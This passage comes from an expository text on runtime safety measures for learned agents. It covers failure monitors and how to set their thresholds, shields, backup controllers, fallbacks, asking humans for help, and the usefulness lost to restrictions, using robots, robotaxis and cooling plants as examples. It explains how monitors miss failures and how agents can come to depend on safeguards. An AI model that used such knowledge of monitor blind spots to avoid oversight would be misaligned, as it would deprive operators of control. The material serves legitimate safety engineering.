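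This calculation limits only false alarms. A monitor that always gives a score of zero raises no false alarms but misses every failure. To limit missed alarms, the operator also needs held-out failures. The delivery robot's log contains five slips, so the operator can note the highest score before each slip and set the threshold at the lowest of the five. The chance of missing the next slip under the same conditions is then at most one in six. A limit of one in 20 would require 19 recorded slips. The threshold that limits missed alarms may be lower than the one that limits false alarms, in which case the operator has to choose between them or find a better monitor.

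Both limits no longer hold when conditions change, because new trips are no longer interchangeable with the old ones. If the operator sets the threshold in July and the low winter sun later raises all the risk scores, most winter trips may set off the alarm. Slips may go unnoticed if a new camera lowers the scores. Retraining the policy can also shift the scores of a monitor that relies on Q-values or internal activity, so such a monitor needs new held-out runs for every version of the policy. The safety proof for a shield remains valid after retraining.

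Rajaprakash and colleagues set the threshold using changed scenes, which makes the held-out runs more like those the robot will face. But they say this does not restore the formal guarantee when conditions change arbitrarily.

A suitable threshold also can't correct a monitor that has learned the wrong signs. Liu and colleagues trained ReAP on seven of ten simulated tasks and used runs from the other three to set its threshold. Its balanced accuracy on those three tasks was 0.68, compared with 0.77 when it was trained on all ten.

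### What each option has to recognise

A restriction requires only a rough idea of when situations will be dangerous. The dispatcher has to know in the morning whether ramps are likely to be wet, but doesn't have to predict when a particular robot will slip. The weakness of a restriction is that it covers only the dangers it describes, so a rule about rain gives no protection against gravel.

A safeguard has to recognise danger in the moment, which is easier for some safeguards than others. The car's backup controller only has to measure gap and speed, and doesn't have to predict whether the policy is about to err. SMARLA and ReAP have to distinguish a run that will fail from one that won't while the two may still look alike, which is harder, but they can sometimes catch failures that nobody has described. Sentinel's erratic-behaviour detector doesn't even need examples of failures.

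A restriction is therefore better for wet ramps, which the operator can describe and usually observe in advance. A safeguard based on distance and speed is better for the slower car around the bend, which is easy to describe but comes into view late. A monitor may be the only one of these tools that reacts to dangers nobody has described. Operators of software agents built on language models also use monitors, although there is no gap or speed to measure. But a monitor can't detect what its inputs don't show. If it received only the CoinRun agent's current image, it couldn't detect the buzzsaw behind the enemy either, although it might if it stored earlier images.

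### From test runs to daily service

For use outside the laboratory, these results show only that some failures give usable signs before they are complete, when conditions resemble those in which the monitor learned. SMARLA was tested only in simulation. Sentinel's real-robot figures come from 20 runs with a chair, and ReAP's from 40 runs on each of three tasks. Liu and colleagues recorded ReAP's alarms but let the robot carry on to see how each run ended. This is a good way to measure recognition, but it doesn't show whether stopping the robot at the alarm would have prevented the failure.

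The tests also contained far more failures than most operators would tolerate. In ReAP's real tasks, between 25 and 50 percent of runs failed, whereas the delivery robot fails on about 6 trips in 1,000. Suppose the robot's monitor catches 80 percent of failures and raises a false alarm on 20 percent of successful trips, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 0.80. In 1,000 trips, it would catch about 5 of the 6 failures and raise about 200 false alarms. Even at SMARLA's highway rate of one false alarm in 20 safe runs, there would be about 50. Whether the operator can accept that many depends on the consequences of each interruption.

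An operator can measure the rates of false and missed alarms by running the monitor silently in service and comparing its alarms with what happens. False alarms would show up within days. Missed alarms would take much longer to measure, because limiting them to one in 20 failures requires 19 real failures, which would take the robot about 3,200 trips. A tester could instead hose down a ramp and produce 19 slips in about 76 crossings. The resulting limit would apply to hosed ramps, and to rain only if the monitor's scores before a slip are similar in both conditions.

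## Whether safeguards and fallbacks hold in practice

A timely alarm prevents an accident only if the safeguard or fallback it triggers can still avert the danger. Engineers can prove this for many shields, backup controllers and barrier functions, but every such proof relies on assumptions about the machine and its surroundings. If any assumption is false, the proof no longer applies, and the safeguard may give no sign of the problem.

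### The car on a wet road

The backup controller in the earlier example takes over when a car going 15 m/s is about 20.8 metres from a stationary obstacle. Its designer assumed that the brakes can slow the car by 6 m/s², a value for dry roads. Suppose rain reduces this to 4 m/s². In the worst case, the learned policy accelerates for another 0.1 seconds before the backup brakes, so the car is going 15.2 m/s with 19.25 metres left. It then hits the obstacle at

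√(15.2² − 2 × 4 × 19.25) ≈ 8.8 m/s,

or about 32 km/h, even though the backup took over on time and braked as hard as it could.

Small errors matter too. A car that starts braking at the last permitted moment hits the obstacle at

v × √(1 − actual braking / assumed braking),

where v is its speed when it starts to brake. If the brakes deliver 5.4 m/s² instead of 6, which is only 10 percent less, the car still hits the obstacle at 4.8 m/s.

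If the designer assumes braking of 4 m/s², the backup takes over at about 30.4 metres. That prevents the collision in the rain, but on a dry road the backup interrupts the policy almost 10 metres earlier than necessary. If the designer instead assumes the most slippery surface in the operating domain of Conrad and Schildbach's motorway planner, where a car can brake at only about 1.5 m/s², the backup has to take over at about 80 metres. It may be better to set the safeguard for wet roads and keep the car off ice, where the safeguard's braking assumption would fail.

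### No safe action left

At 20.8 metres on the wet road, a car that can only brake has no safe action left. A shield can also run out of safe actions when its model is correct, because its rules may conflict. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) call a set of rules realizable if, in every situation the shield could face, at least one action satisfies all of them. They check this with a logic program before deployment.

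Their main test was a simulated robot that crosses an unfamiliar space without a map, using a laser scanner that measures the distance to obstacles in fixed directions. One group of rules forbids any move that would cause a collision in the next step. With these rules alone, the robot often moved back and forth in front of an obstacle until its time ran out, so the researchers added a rule against repeating an action in the same place within a certain number of steps. This rule can conflict with the collision rules. If the only move that avoids a collision is a left turn that the robot has just made in that place, the shield blocks every move.

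How often the robot ran out of permitted actions depended on how long the shield remembered past actions and how finely it distinguished them. With the longest memory and the coarsest distinctions, this happened in 336 of 500 test episodes. With the same memory and the finest distinctions, it never happened, but the logical check showed that situations with no permitted action still existed. Five hundred episodes without a failure show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the true rate is below about 0.6 percent. In a fleet that makes thousands of trips a week, robots could still run out of permitted actions on dozens of them.

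With a version of the shield that passed the check, four agents that had collided in 1 to 4 percent of episodes no longer collided, and they reached their targets slightly more often. Kim and colleagues also took the scanner readings away from one trained agent, which then collided in 78 percent of episodes. The shield, which still had the readings, reduced this to about 1 percent. The researchers attribute the remaining collisions to gaps between the scanner's beams and say that more beams would prevent them.

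### What the sensors miss

A designer can make the shield account for such gaps. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) did this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* for simulated agents that observe only part of their surroundings. Their shield tracks every state the agent might be in, given the agent's observations and actions so far. It allows an action only if the agent could still follow the safety rule whichever of these states it is in.

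If the delivery robot's camera can't distinguish wet concrete from dry, the shield has to treat the ramp as possibly wet, so it allows only actions that are safe on a wet ramp, even in fine weather. The robot can get the shield to allow more actions by gathering information. In one of the simulated tasks, an agent with a short range of vision had to reach an exit without meeting a faster robot. When the shield blocked two of its moves, the agent scanned the whole grid, which narrowed down where the other robot could be. The delivery robot could similarly test its grip at the foot of the ramp.

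This shield needs no probabilities, but its model must include everything that can happen. Agents using the shield never broke the safety rule in 5,000 training episodes. However, the researchers derived the shield from the same models that generated the simulated tasks, so this result confirms the proof but does not show how well anyone could write such a model for a real street.

### When conditions change

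A model can also be correct at first and become outdated. *Fear Field* (Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues, 2023) simulated this with a robot on a grid of 100 squares, 16 of them holes. A small neural network predicted where each move would take the robot, and a shield blocked moves into a hole. After 350 episodes, the researchers made the floor slippery, so that each move carried the robot one square further. The network still predicted the shorter moves, so the shield let the robot slide into holes until the network had retrained on new data.

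A remedy called Fear Field widens the forbidden zone around each hole by the size of the prediction error. If the robot lands one square further than predicted, the shield also blocks moves that would end within one square of a hole. The extra margin disappears once the retrained network has predicted 800 steps in a row correctly.

Averaged over 50 trials, the probability of reaching an unsafe state was 0.77 percent without a shield, 0.0156 percent with an ordinary shield and 0.0018 percent with Fear Field. In 60 percent of trials, the robot with Fear Field never fell into a hole. But it took longer to learn a new route after the floor changed, and in 2 of the 50 trials it failed to settle on a route after the floor changed back.

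A car could apply the same idea by comparing the braking it commands with the braking it gets. If it measured 4 m/s² instead of 6, it would move the takeover point from 20.8 to 30.4 metres. But it would first have to brake hard on the wet road, perhaps in front of the obstacle. Fear Field has the same weakness because it reacts only after a move has gone differently than predicted. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* updates its shield continuously from new data, but the agent has to try a blocked action to learn whether it has become safe.

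### Allowing for error from the start

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, treat the model as uncertain. Their method uses sampled data to calculate a range for each probability in the model, wide enough that, with 95 percent confidence, every range contains its true value. The shield then limits the agent's total risk under the worst values in these ranges.

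It does this with a risk budget. At each step, the agent has to assign a budget to every state that might come next, and the shield accepts the step only if

worst-case average of the assigned budgets ≤ current budget.

These declarations help in Heck and colleagues' example, where a coin toss decides between the east and west ramps and the total crash risk may not exceed 50 percent. A policy that crashes only on the east ramp assigns a risk budget of 100 percent to that ramp and zero to the other, which averages to the permitted 50 percent. A policy that crashes on both ramps would need 100 percent for each, so the shield rejects it before the coin toss. The drawback is that the agent, or a program acting for it, has to supply the budgets.

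The researchers tested the method on two versions each of three simulated tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. With small or moderate numbers of samples, shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often exceeded the risk limit, though their agents earned high rewards. The robust shields stayed within the limit. Their agents earned less with few samples, but came close to the rewards earned under a shield built from the true probabilities as samples accumulated. In a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples left the probability ranges so wide that no robust shield could meet the limit. The measured risks are rough because each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, repeated for three training runs.

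Suppose the delivery robot's operator accepts at most a 2 percent risk of slipping on a wet ramp, and a retrained robot has made 60 test crossings without a slip. A shield that uses the observed slip rate of zero opens the ramps. The 95 percent range that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues would use reaches up to about 6 percent, so a robust shield keeps the ramps closed until the robot has made about 183 crossings without a slip. The range accounts only for chance in the sample. If all 183 crossings took place in summer, the slip rate on ramps covered in November leaves may fall outside it.

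### Whether the agent comes to rely on its safeguard

A wrong assumption behind a safeguard does more damage if the agent often goes right up to the limit the safeguard enforces. An agent trained with a backup brake may do this, because it never had to learn to brake in time.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to study this and related questions in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. In their docking task, a simulated spacecraft must come within 20 metres of another at less than 0.2 m/s. A backup controller enforces a speed limit that falls as the distance shrinks. The researchers tested the trained policies with and without the backup. The table shows their results for one learning algorithm and one type of backup. In half the cases, the agent received a small penalty during training each time the backup intervened.

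| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with safeguard | Success without safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Balancing a pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent on the safeguard. Even among agents trained with the same setup, some became dependent and others didn't, depending on the random seed.

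The training data help explain why agents come to depend on the safeguard. When the backup replaces a dangerous command, the learning algorithm records the agent's own command together with the good outcome that the backup produced, so approaching too fast seems to end well. Penalizing the agent for each intervention counteracts this, though not reliably. In two-dimensional docking, recording the backup's action instead of the agent's didn't prevent dependence. When the safeguard was off, only agents that had trained without it and were penalized for breaking the safety rules did consistently well. Training that way is reasonable in a simulator, but not on a real spacecraft.

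Carr and colleagues seem to contradict this, since they report that agents remain safe after initial training behind a shield. Their results support that claim only when the shield is removed gradually. On average over their six tasks, agents without a shield broke the safety rule 3,153 times in 5,000 training episodes. Agents broke the rule 1,867 times when the researchers abruptly removed the shield after the first 1,000 episodes, and 27 times when they phased it out. After learning, the figures were 1,023 without a shield, 502 with abrupt removal and 5 with gradual removal.

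The two studies differ in what the agent can learn once protection weakens. Carr and colleagues applied the fading shield with a probability that fell from 1 to 0 while training continued. An agent that chose a forbidden action while the shield was off experienced the consequences and could adjust, and the shield still blocked most of its other mistakes. Hamilton and colleagues trained their agents with full protection, then removed it without training them further. An agent apparently doesn't learn what is dangerous just because a safeguard keeps preventing it, but it can learn this while the safeguard fades. There were still 27 violations during this learning, so it should also be done in a simulator.

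Some researchers accept that an agent may depend on its safeguard. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained behind a filter can eventually perform as well as any safe agent if the filter prevents every violation and blocks no more than necessary. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots to cooperate with their filter and calls it critical to use the same filter in deployment. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), removing the safeguard and its penalty noticeably worsened control of a simulated cart with a pole and a simulated quadrotor. The experiment removed both together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

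Letting an agent depend on a safeguard is reasonable if the safeguard rarely fails and its failures are unrelated to the agent's difficulties. If the safeguard failed at random in one docking in 100, the agent that succeeds 92 percent of the time with it and 34 percent without it would succeed in about 91.4 percent of dockings, a drop of about 0.6 percentage points. The wet road is different because rain weakens the brakes on every trip at once. A policy that leaves all hard braking to its backup regularly reaches the 20.8-metre limit, so it would soon hit something in the rain.

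An operator can test whether a policy relies on its safeguard by switching the safeguard off in a simulator, and should repeat the test after every retraining. A policy can't have learned to rely on a safeguard added after training, but it may start to if training resumes.

### Stopping safely

The obvious fallback for many machines is to stop. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard, but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

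The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact and therefore moved the car out of traffic instead of keeping it in place. California had suspended Cruise's permits later in October 2023, and in November the company recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to a collision.

Pulling over is sensible after a scraped door, since a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another accident. But to choose between pulling over and stopping in place, the software had to identify what the car had hit and, if it was a person, where that person was now. The fallback depended on the same perception system that had just misjudged the crash. A simpler rule would keep the car in place after any contact with a possible pedestrian until a person had checked. That rule would have needed much less information,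 but it would also have left more cars standing in the road.

That problem arose in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and according to the company they passed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote operators to confirm their decisions. So many requests arrived at once that they piled up, and cars waited in junctions while traffic backed up around them. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next day. It then said it would send its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

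It was defensible for each of these cars to wait when it was uncertain. The harm came from many of them waiting at the same time, in streets that ambulances and fire engines also needed. A test of one car at one dark junction would have missed this. Operators therefore also have to consider what could trigger the fallback across the whole fleet, such as a power cut, a storm or a faulty software update. Suspending the service, as Waymo did, keeps more cars from setting out, but those already on the road still need somewhere to go.

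### Handing over to another policy

Stopping a robot arm does not finish its task, so some designers use a second learned policy as the fallback. In *AEGIS* (June 2026), Josef Chen of the company KAIKAKU tested this in simulation by pairing a small policy that normally controls the arm with one about nine times as large. Both work from camera images and written instructions. When a monitor predicts failure from the small policy's internal activity, the large policy takes over for at least 30 steps.

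Chen ran the same 700 episodes under several arrangements. The small policy alone failed in 646 and succeeded in 54. When the monitor could switch control to the large policy, 65 of the failures became successes, but 10 of the successes became failures. Overall success rose from 7.7 to 15.6 percent, with the large policy in control for 38 percent of the steps. The monitor's timing helped, since switching to the large policy for a similar share of the time without regard to the monitor turned only 30 failures into successes and 17 successes into failures.

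The size of the benefit is less certain, because repeated runs of the simulator don't always give the same result. When Chen recalculated the comparison with alternative runs, the typical advantage over badly timed switching fell by about half, though it never disappeared. Another comparison method, which returns the arm to an earlier point and tries again, rescued more failures (15.5 percent against 10.1 percent). But the paper describes this method as using the small policy in one place and a strong one in another, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

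The large policy succeeded in 36.0 percent of episodes when it was in control from the start. An operator with enough computing power to run it all the time should do so, and Chen's argument for switching is that it saves computation. Of the episodes that the small policy failed, the large one completed about 32 percent when it had control from the start and about 10 percent when the monitor switched to it. This difference suggests how much a fallback can lose by taking over in the middle of a task.

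A fallback with these proportions would do far more harm than good for an agent that usually succeeds. The delivery robot fails on about 6 trips in 1,000. If its fallback rescued a tenth of the failed trips and spoiled 10 in every 54 successful ones, as in Chen's test, it would save less than one trip in 1,000 and ruin about 184. A better monitor would raise fewer false alarms, but the operator should still measure how many successful trips a fallback spoils before relying on it.

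### Asking a person

A person may know what to do when neither the agent nor a backup does, but the person's attention is limited. A simple rule is that the agent should ask if

p × L > c,

where p is the probability that it errs by acting alone, L is the loss if it does, and c is the cost of asking, including the delay. Suppose a slip costs the delivery robot's operator 200 euros and a question costs 2 euros. The robot should then ask whenever the risk exceeds 1 percent. On a wet ramp, the expected loss is 0.25 × 200 = 50 euros, so it asks. On its other trips, where it fails once in 1,000, the expected loss is 20 cents, so it doesn't.

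This assumes that the answer is always right. If following the person's advice leads to the same loss with probability q, the rule becomes

(p − q) × L > c.

With q at 5 percent, the robot should ask only if its own risk exceeds 6 percent. The rule also needs a realistic value of p, which a flawed agent may not have. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin showed no sign of trouble, so a rule based on its confidence probably would not have made it ask.

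Judging each decision separately can also be too lenient when an error is irreparable, because small risks add up over many trips. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models this problem with an agent that faces a long series of situations and can either act or ask a mentor what to do in each one. The agent tries to maximise the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each situation, while asking as rarely as possible.

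They first prove that if nothing limits how complicated the mentor's behaviour can be, an agent must either keep asking the mentor in a constant share of rounds or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, however, the agent can learn to predict what the mentor would do, and ask whenever the situation is too unlike those in which it has seen the mentor choose the action it is considering. Over time, the share of rounds in which it asks approaches zero, and its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's.

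For the robot, this means asking for help often on its first wet ramps and less often later. The proof assumes that what is safe in one situation is likely to be safe in similar ones, and the agent needs a measure of similarity that reflects this. If wet and dry concrete look alike in the camera image, the robot will treat a wet ramp as familiar and drive up without asking. The theory also assumes that a mentor answers in time, however many agents are asking, and it can't make the agent safer than that mentor.

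People are often slow to take back control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, a 2017 driving-simulator experiment, Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 940 metres in 26 seconds. UN Regulation No. 157 normally lets an automatic stop begin ten seconds after the alert, so the slowest of these drivers would have responded long after the car had started to brake.

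A person who is supposed to watch continuously may react even later. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the self-driving software was in control and relied on the safety driver to intervene. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the driver was distracted by her phone and looked back at the road only about a second before the impact.

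Prompt answers can also be wrong, as when a remote operator misjudged a school bus for one of Waymo's cars. And answers that are usually prompt can become slow when many agents ask at once, as happened during the power cut in San Francisco. Suppose one operator answers questions for 40 delivery robots and needs a minute on average for each question. If 40 questions arrive per hour at random times, and the time each one takes also varies randomly, a robot waits three minutes on average for its answer. At 55 questions per hour, it waits 12 minutes on average. Above 60, the queue keeps growing until questions arrive more slowly. People who approve the actions of software agents face the same limit, and may start approving requests without reading them.

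The operator can add staff on rainy days, but having the robots request help at the foot of a ramp matters more, because a 12-minute wait there only causes a delay.

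## How much usefulness each option costs

If a delivery robot has to wait 12 minutes at the foot of a ramp, its parcel arrives late, but if the operator has closed the ramp, the parcel doesn't arrive at all. An operator can compare such losses by tracking four things. Tasks refused are those the agent never starts because of the restriction or safeguard. Tasks slowed are those it finishes late, for example because a safeguard made it stop and ask. Reward lost is the drop in the agent's average reward, which can reflect a longer route or a higher electricity bill. Errors left are those that still happen with the restriction or safeguard in place.

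### A million trips

In an example with invented numbers, a fleet of driverless taxis makes 1,000,000 trips a year. On 1 percent of the trips, or 10,000, the agent meets a situation in which it is known to err, and it errs on 2 percent of those trips, or 200. On the other 990,000 trips, it errs once per 100,000, or about 10 times. The total is about 210 errors a year.

Suppose a restriction withholds 95 percent of the trips that would meet the error situation and, by mistake, 3 percent of the ordinary trips. In total, 9,500 + 29,700 = 39,200 trips are withheld, and about 20 errors remain. The operator gives up 206 trips for each error avoided, and 76 percent of the withheld trips would never have met the error situation.

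A safeguard that stops 90 percent of the errors in the situation leaves about 30 errors and refuses no trips. The table also shows the restriction and the safeguard combined, assuming the safeguard works equally well in the situations the restriction misses.

| Measure | Trips withheld | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 210 |
| Restriction | 39,200 | 20 |
| Safeguard | 0 | 30 |
| Both | 39,200 | 11 |

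The restriction leaves about ten fewer errors than the safeguard but loses 39,200 trips. If delays don't matter, the restriction is better only when an error is worse than losing about 3,800 trips. At a profit of 5 euros per trip, those trips are worth 19,000 euros. A scraped bumper costs less than that, and a serious injury costs far more.

Adding the restriction to the safeguard avoids about 19 more errors, with about 2,000 trips lost for each error avoided. These figures hold only if the restriction and the safeguard fail independently. If both depend on the same rain gauge, the safeguard will miss many of the wet roads that the restriction misses.

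The price of a restriction depends on how common the situation is and how precisely the operator can describe it. Let p be the share of trips that meet the situation, r the share of those that the restriction recognises, and f the share of ordinary trips it wrongly excludes. The agent errs at the rate e₁ in the situation and e₀ elsewhere. Then

trips withheld per error avoided = (rp + f(1 − p)) / (rpe₁ + f(1 − p)e₀).

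With no wrong exclusions, this figure is 1/e₁, or 50 trips, because the agent handles 49 out of 50 error situations correctly. If the situation were ten times rarer and nothing else changed, the figure would rise from 206 trips to about 1,600. A restriction therefore gives up the fewest trips per error prevented when the situation is common, is easy to recognise and often ends badly.

Delays reduce the safeguard's advantage over the restriction. If the safeguard interrupts every trip in the error situation and 3 percent of ordinary trips, for two minutes each, the 39,700 interruptions take as much time as 3,970 trips of 20 minutes. The restriction then becomes worthwhile when an error is as bad as losing about 3,400 trips. If each interruption meant a 12-minute wait for a remote operator, that threshold would fall to about 1,500 trips.

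Correcting the agent takes engineering time and testing, and the operator usually keeps another measure in place until the correction is ready. If retraining the taxis takes six weeks and the restriction applies throughout, the operator loses about 4,500 trips once, compared with 39,200 every year if it keeps the restriction and never corrects the agent.

### When people make the withheld trips

Many passengers whose trips are withheld will travel anyway, and somebody else will drive them. The figures so far leave out these replacement trips. On the 39,200 withheld trips, the agent would have made about 190 errors, or one error per 206 trips. If human drivers take over all these trips and err more often than that, the restriction adds errors.

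The restriction does much less well when compared with the safeguard. It leaves fewer errors only if the human drivers err less than once in about 3,800 trips. If they err once in 1,000, they make 39 errors on the withheld trips, which brings the total to 59. That is far fewer than 210, but almost twice as many as with the safeguard. About 30 of the 39 errors happen on ordinary trips that the restriction excluded by mistake, where the agent would have made 0.3 errors.

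The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers, compared the crash rates of real robotaxis and human drivers in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The robotaxi data came from crash reports that companies must file with the federal government. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, whereas people leave around half of all crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers therefore read each report and kept only the crashes for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. They compared these with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

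In Phoenix, Waymo's driverless cars had 31 such crashes in 28.2 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Their rate of 1.10 per million miles was 76 percent lower than the human rate of 4.63. Allowing for chance, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere between about 0.75 and 1.56. If Waymo gave up a million miles of average Phoenix driving to human drivers, we would expect about 3.5 more crash involvements.

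However, a restriction excludes the conditions in which the agent is worst, rather than average driving. If people crashed at their usual rate in those conditions, Waymo would have to crash more than 4.2 times as often there as it does on average before handing the trips over to people reduced crashes. In San Francisco, where Waymo's rate was 1.56 and people's was 2.40, about 1.5 times would be enough. The same restriction could therefore prevent crashes in San Francisco and cause them in the other city. People also crash more in conditions such as rain, so Waymo's rate there would have to be even higher for the restriction to help.

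Teoh and colleagues could not calculate rates for particular conditions because nobody had published the miles driven on wet roads or in the dark. Their study also cannot show whether Waymo's ten-week withdrawal from freeways in 2026 prevented crashes, because none of the driverless miles they counted were on freeways.

The researchers say perhaps their chief limitation is that they had to judge which crashes people would report. They counted doubtful cases as crashes, which if anything makes Waymo look worse. But drivers in Arizona must report damage above $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, so the human figure for Phoenix may include more minor crashes.

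The injury figures are harder to use. Across the study's four cities, Waymo's cars were in 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile, but nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes studied had nobody inside who could be hurt. A human-driven car that replaces a robotaxi always has at least a driver in it.

Empty cars also add traffic, and Teoh and colleagues point out that this could reduce or reverse the benefit. At the Phoenix rates, robotaxis would be in as many crashes as the human drivers they replaced if they drove 4.2 miles for every human mile. At the San Francisco rates, the figure is 1.5 miles. Neither figure includes crashes that heavier traffic might cause among other vehicles.

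The effect of a restriction also depends on what passengers do instead. The human rate includes drunk and distracted drivers. A passenger who takes a taxi with a sober professional driver probably runs a lower risk than 4.63, and one who drives home tired runs a higher one. Others will take a train or stay at home. The Phoenix figures are good evidence that a broad restriction on Waymo's cars, such as a ban on all night driving, could do more harm than good, but they are little help in judging a narrow one.

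### Reward under a stricter shield

A shield doesn't rule out any tasks, but it can force the agent to take a longer route. Researchers have measured this effect by training agents under shields with different limits on the risk of each action.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026) tests shields on an agent that crosses a grid with slippery tiles next to lava. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for slipping into the lava. The researchers trained it five times with a shield that limited risk to 1 percent, five times with a limit of 0.1 percent, and five times without a shield. A stricter limit forces the agent to stay further from the lava. With either shield, the agent earned high rewards early in training and slipped only a few times, and the researchers report no loss of reward under the stricter limit. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable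 reward, but it kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

The experiment was poorly suited to detecting a cost, however. The description of the lava task mentions no charge for extra steps, so a detour may have reduced the reward very little. A trip that ends in the lava with probability q has an expected reward of

(1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q.

The average reward is 0.98 at a risk of 1 percent and 0.998 at 0.1 percent, a difference that would be hard to see in a learning curve. This reward also treats a slip as no worse than losing two successful trips. The taxi operator's restriction, which gives up 206 trips for each error it prevents, would never be worthwhile under such a reward.

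In an experiment in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, shielding did reduce the agent's reward. A drone delivered a parcel between buildings, with a 5 percent chance at each step that the wind would push it sideways, and each extra step slightly reduced its reward. With a risk limit of 3 or 5 percent over the next 20 steps, the drone learned to fly between the buildings, slightly further from the walls than an unshielded drone. With a limit of zero, it had to fly all the way around a building, and its final reward was lower.

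A risk limit of zero caused a loss because every route between the buildings on this map carried some risk. Removing the last few percent of risk therefore meant giving up the drone's whole short cut. An engineer who tightens a limit in small steps may see no loss for a while and then a sudden one, so it is better to test several limits than to assume that the loss grows evenly.

### When a shield raises the reward

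Many researchers who work on shields think that safety need not reduce reward. In the drone experiment, the shielded agents that could take some risk learned faster and received more reward than the agent without a shield. Carr and colleagues also report that a shield can speed up learning and improve the final policy.

They explain this with an agent that can enter one of three areas at the start. Area A is a dead end, and area B always leads to the goal. Area C usually leads there too, perhaps by a shorter path, but sometimes ends in disaster. An untrained agent that chooses at random spends only a third of its episodes in B. If it avoids the disaster early on, it may even come to prefer C. A shield that closes A and C sends every episode into B, so the agent gathers three times as much useful experience.

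This works best when rewards are sparse, meaning the agent gets no reward until it has almost finished the task and so has little guidance along the way. It also requires someone to know the environment fairly well in advance. Learning improved less when Carr and colleagues gave the agent only a running list of the states it might be in, without blocking any actions.

A shield can't raise the best reward that is possible in principle, because every policy it permits is also available without it:

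best reward with the shield ≤ best reward without it.

A shield raises the final reward only when the unshielded agent would have failed to find its best policy. In another drone experiment in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, where the task was to avoid a second drone, the unshielded agent eventually earned about as much reward as the shielded one but took much longer to get there.

Shields can also slow learning. An agent may learn its task better after visiting some unsafe states, which a strict shield prevents. Replacing the agent's actions can obscure which action earned the reward, as in the docking task. If the shield forbids states that are merely unfortunate, Carr and colleagues suggest phasing it out after early training.

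Faster learning helps an operator whose agent is already deployed only if they retrain it. Otherwise, the policy has finished learning, and a new shield can only leave its actions alone or change them. Changing them may still raise the reward if it prevents heavily penalized accidents.

### Narrower limits in cooling plants

In industry, limiting what an agent may do can raise the electricity bill. In 2018, Google let a learned system directly control the cooling in its data centres. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), the system reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and predicts how possible settings would affect energy use. It discards settings in which it has little confidence and, from those that meet the safety limits, picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use. The local control system then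 checks that choice against its own limits.

Google kept the system within a narrower range of settings than it might have used. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this gave up some energy savings, but don't say how much. Over nine months, the improvement in energy use per unit of cooling over the period before automatic control grew from 12 to about 30 percent. They attribute the growth to more data, and planned to widen the limits later.

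Google (2016) reported that an earlier version of the system, which only made recommendations, cut cooling energy by 40 percent in a live test. The ten-point difference between that result and the 2018 figure doesn't measure how much of the energy saving was lost to the narrower limits, because the test compared periods with the recommendations switched on and off in one data centre, while the 2018 figure was a twelve-month average against past performance.

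Public sources also have not established that Google's system used reinforcement learning, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). However, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), written partly by staff of Google and its AI company DeepMind, describes its algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres.

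Their trials took place at a university and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Control alternated daily between the learned system and the existing rule-based controller, so that both faced similar weather. The learned system used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other. Both trials were temporary field experiments, and they measured only the savings within the system's limits. The researchers would have had to run the system with wider limits to find out how much the limits reduced those savings.

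Their method does make clear where such a cost comes from. At each step, the program draws 100,000 permitted combinations of settings, and several neural networks predict the consequences of each. It keeps a combination a only if

μ(a) + ασ(a) ≤ u,

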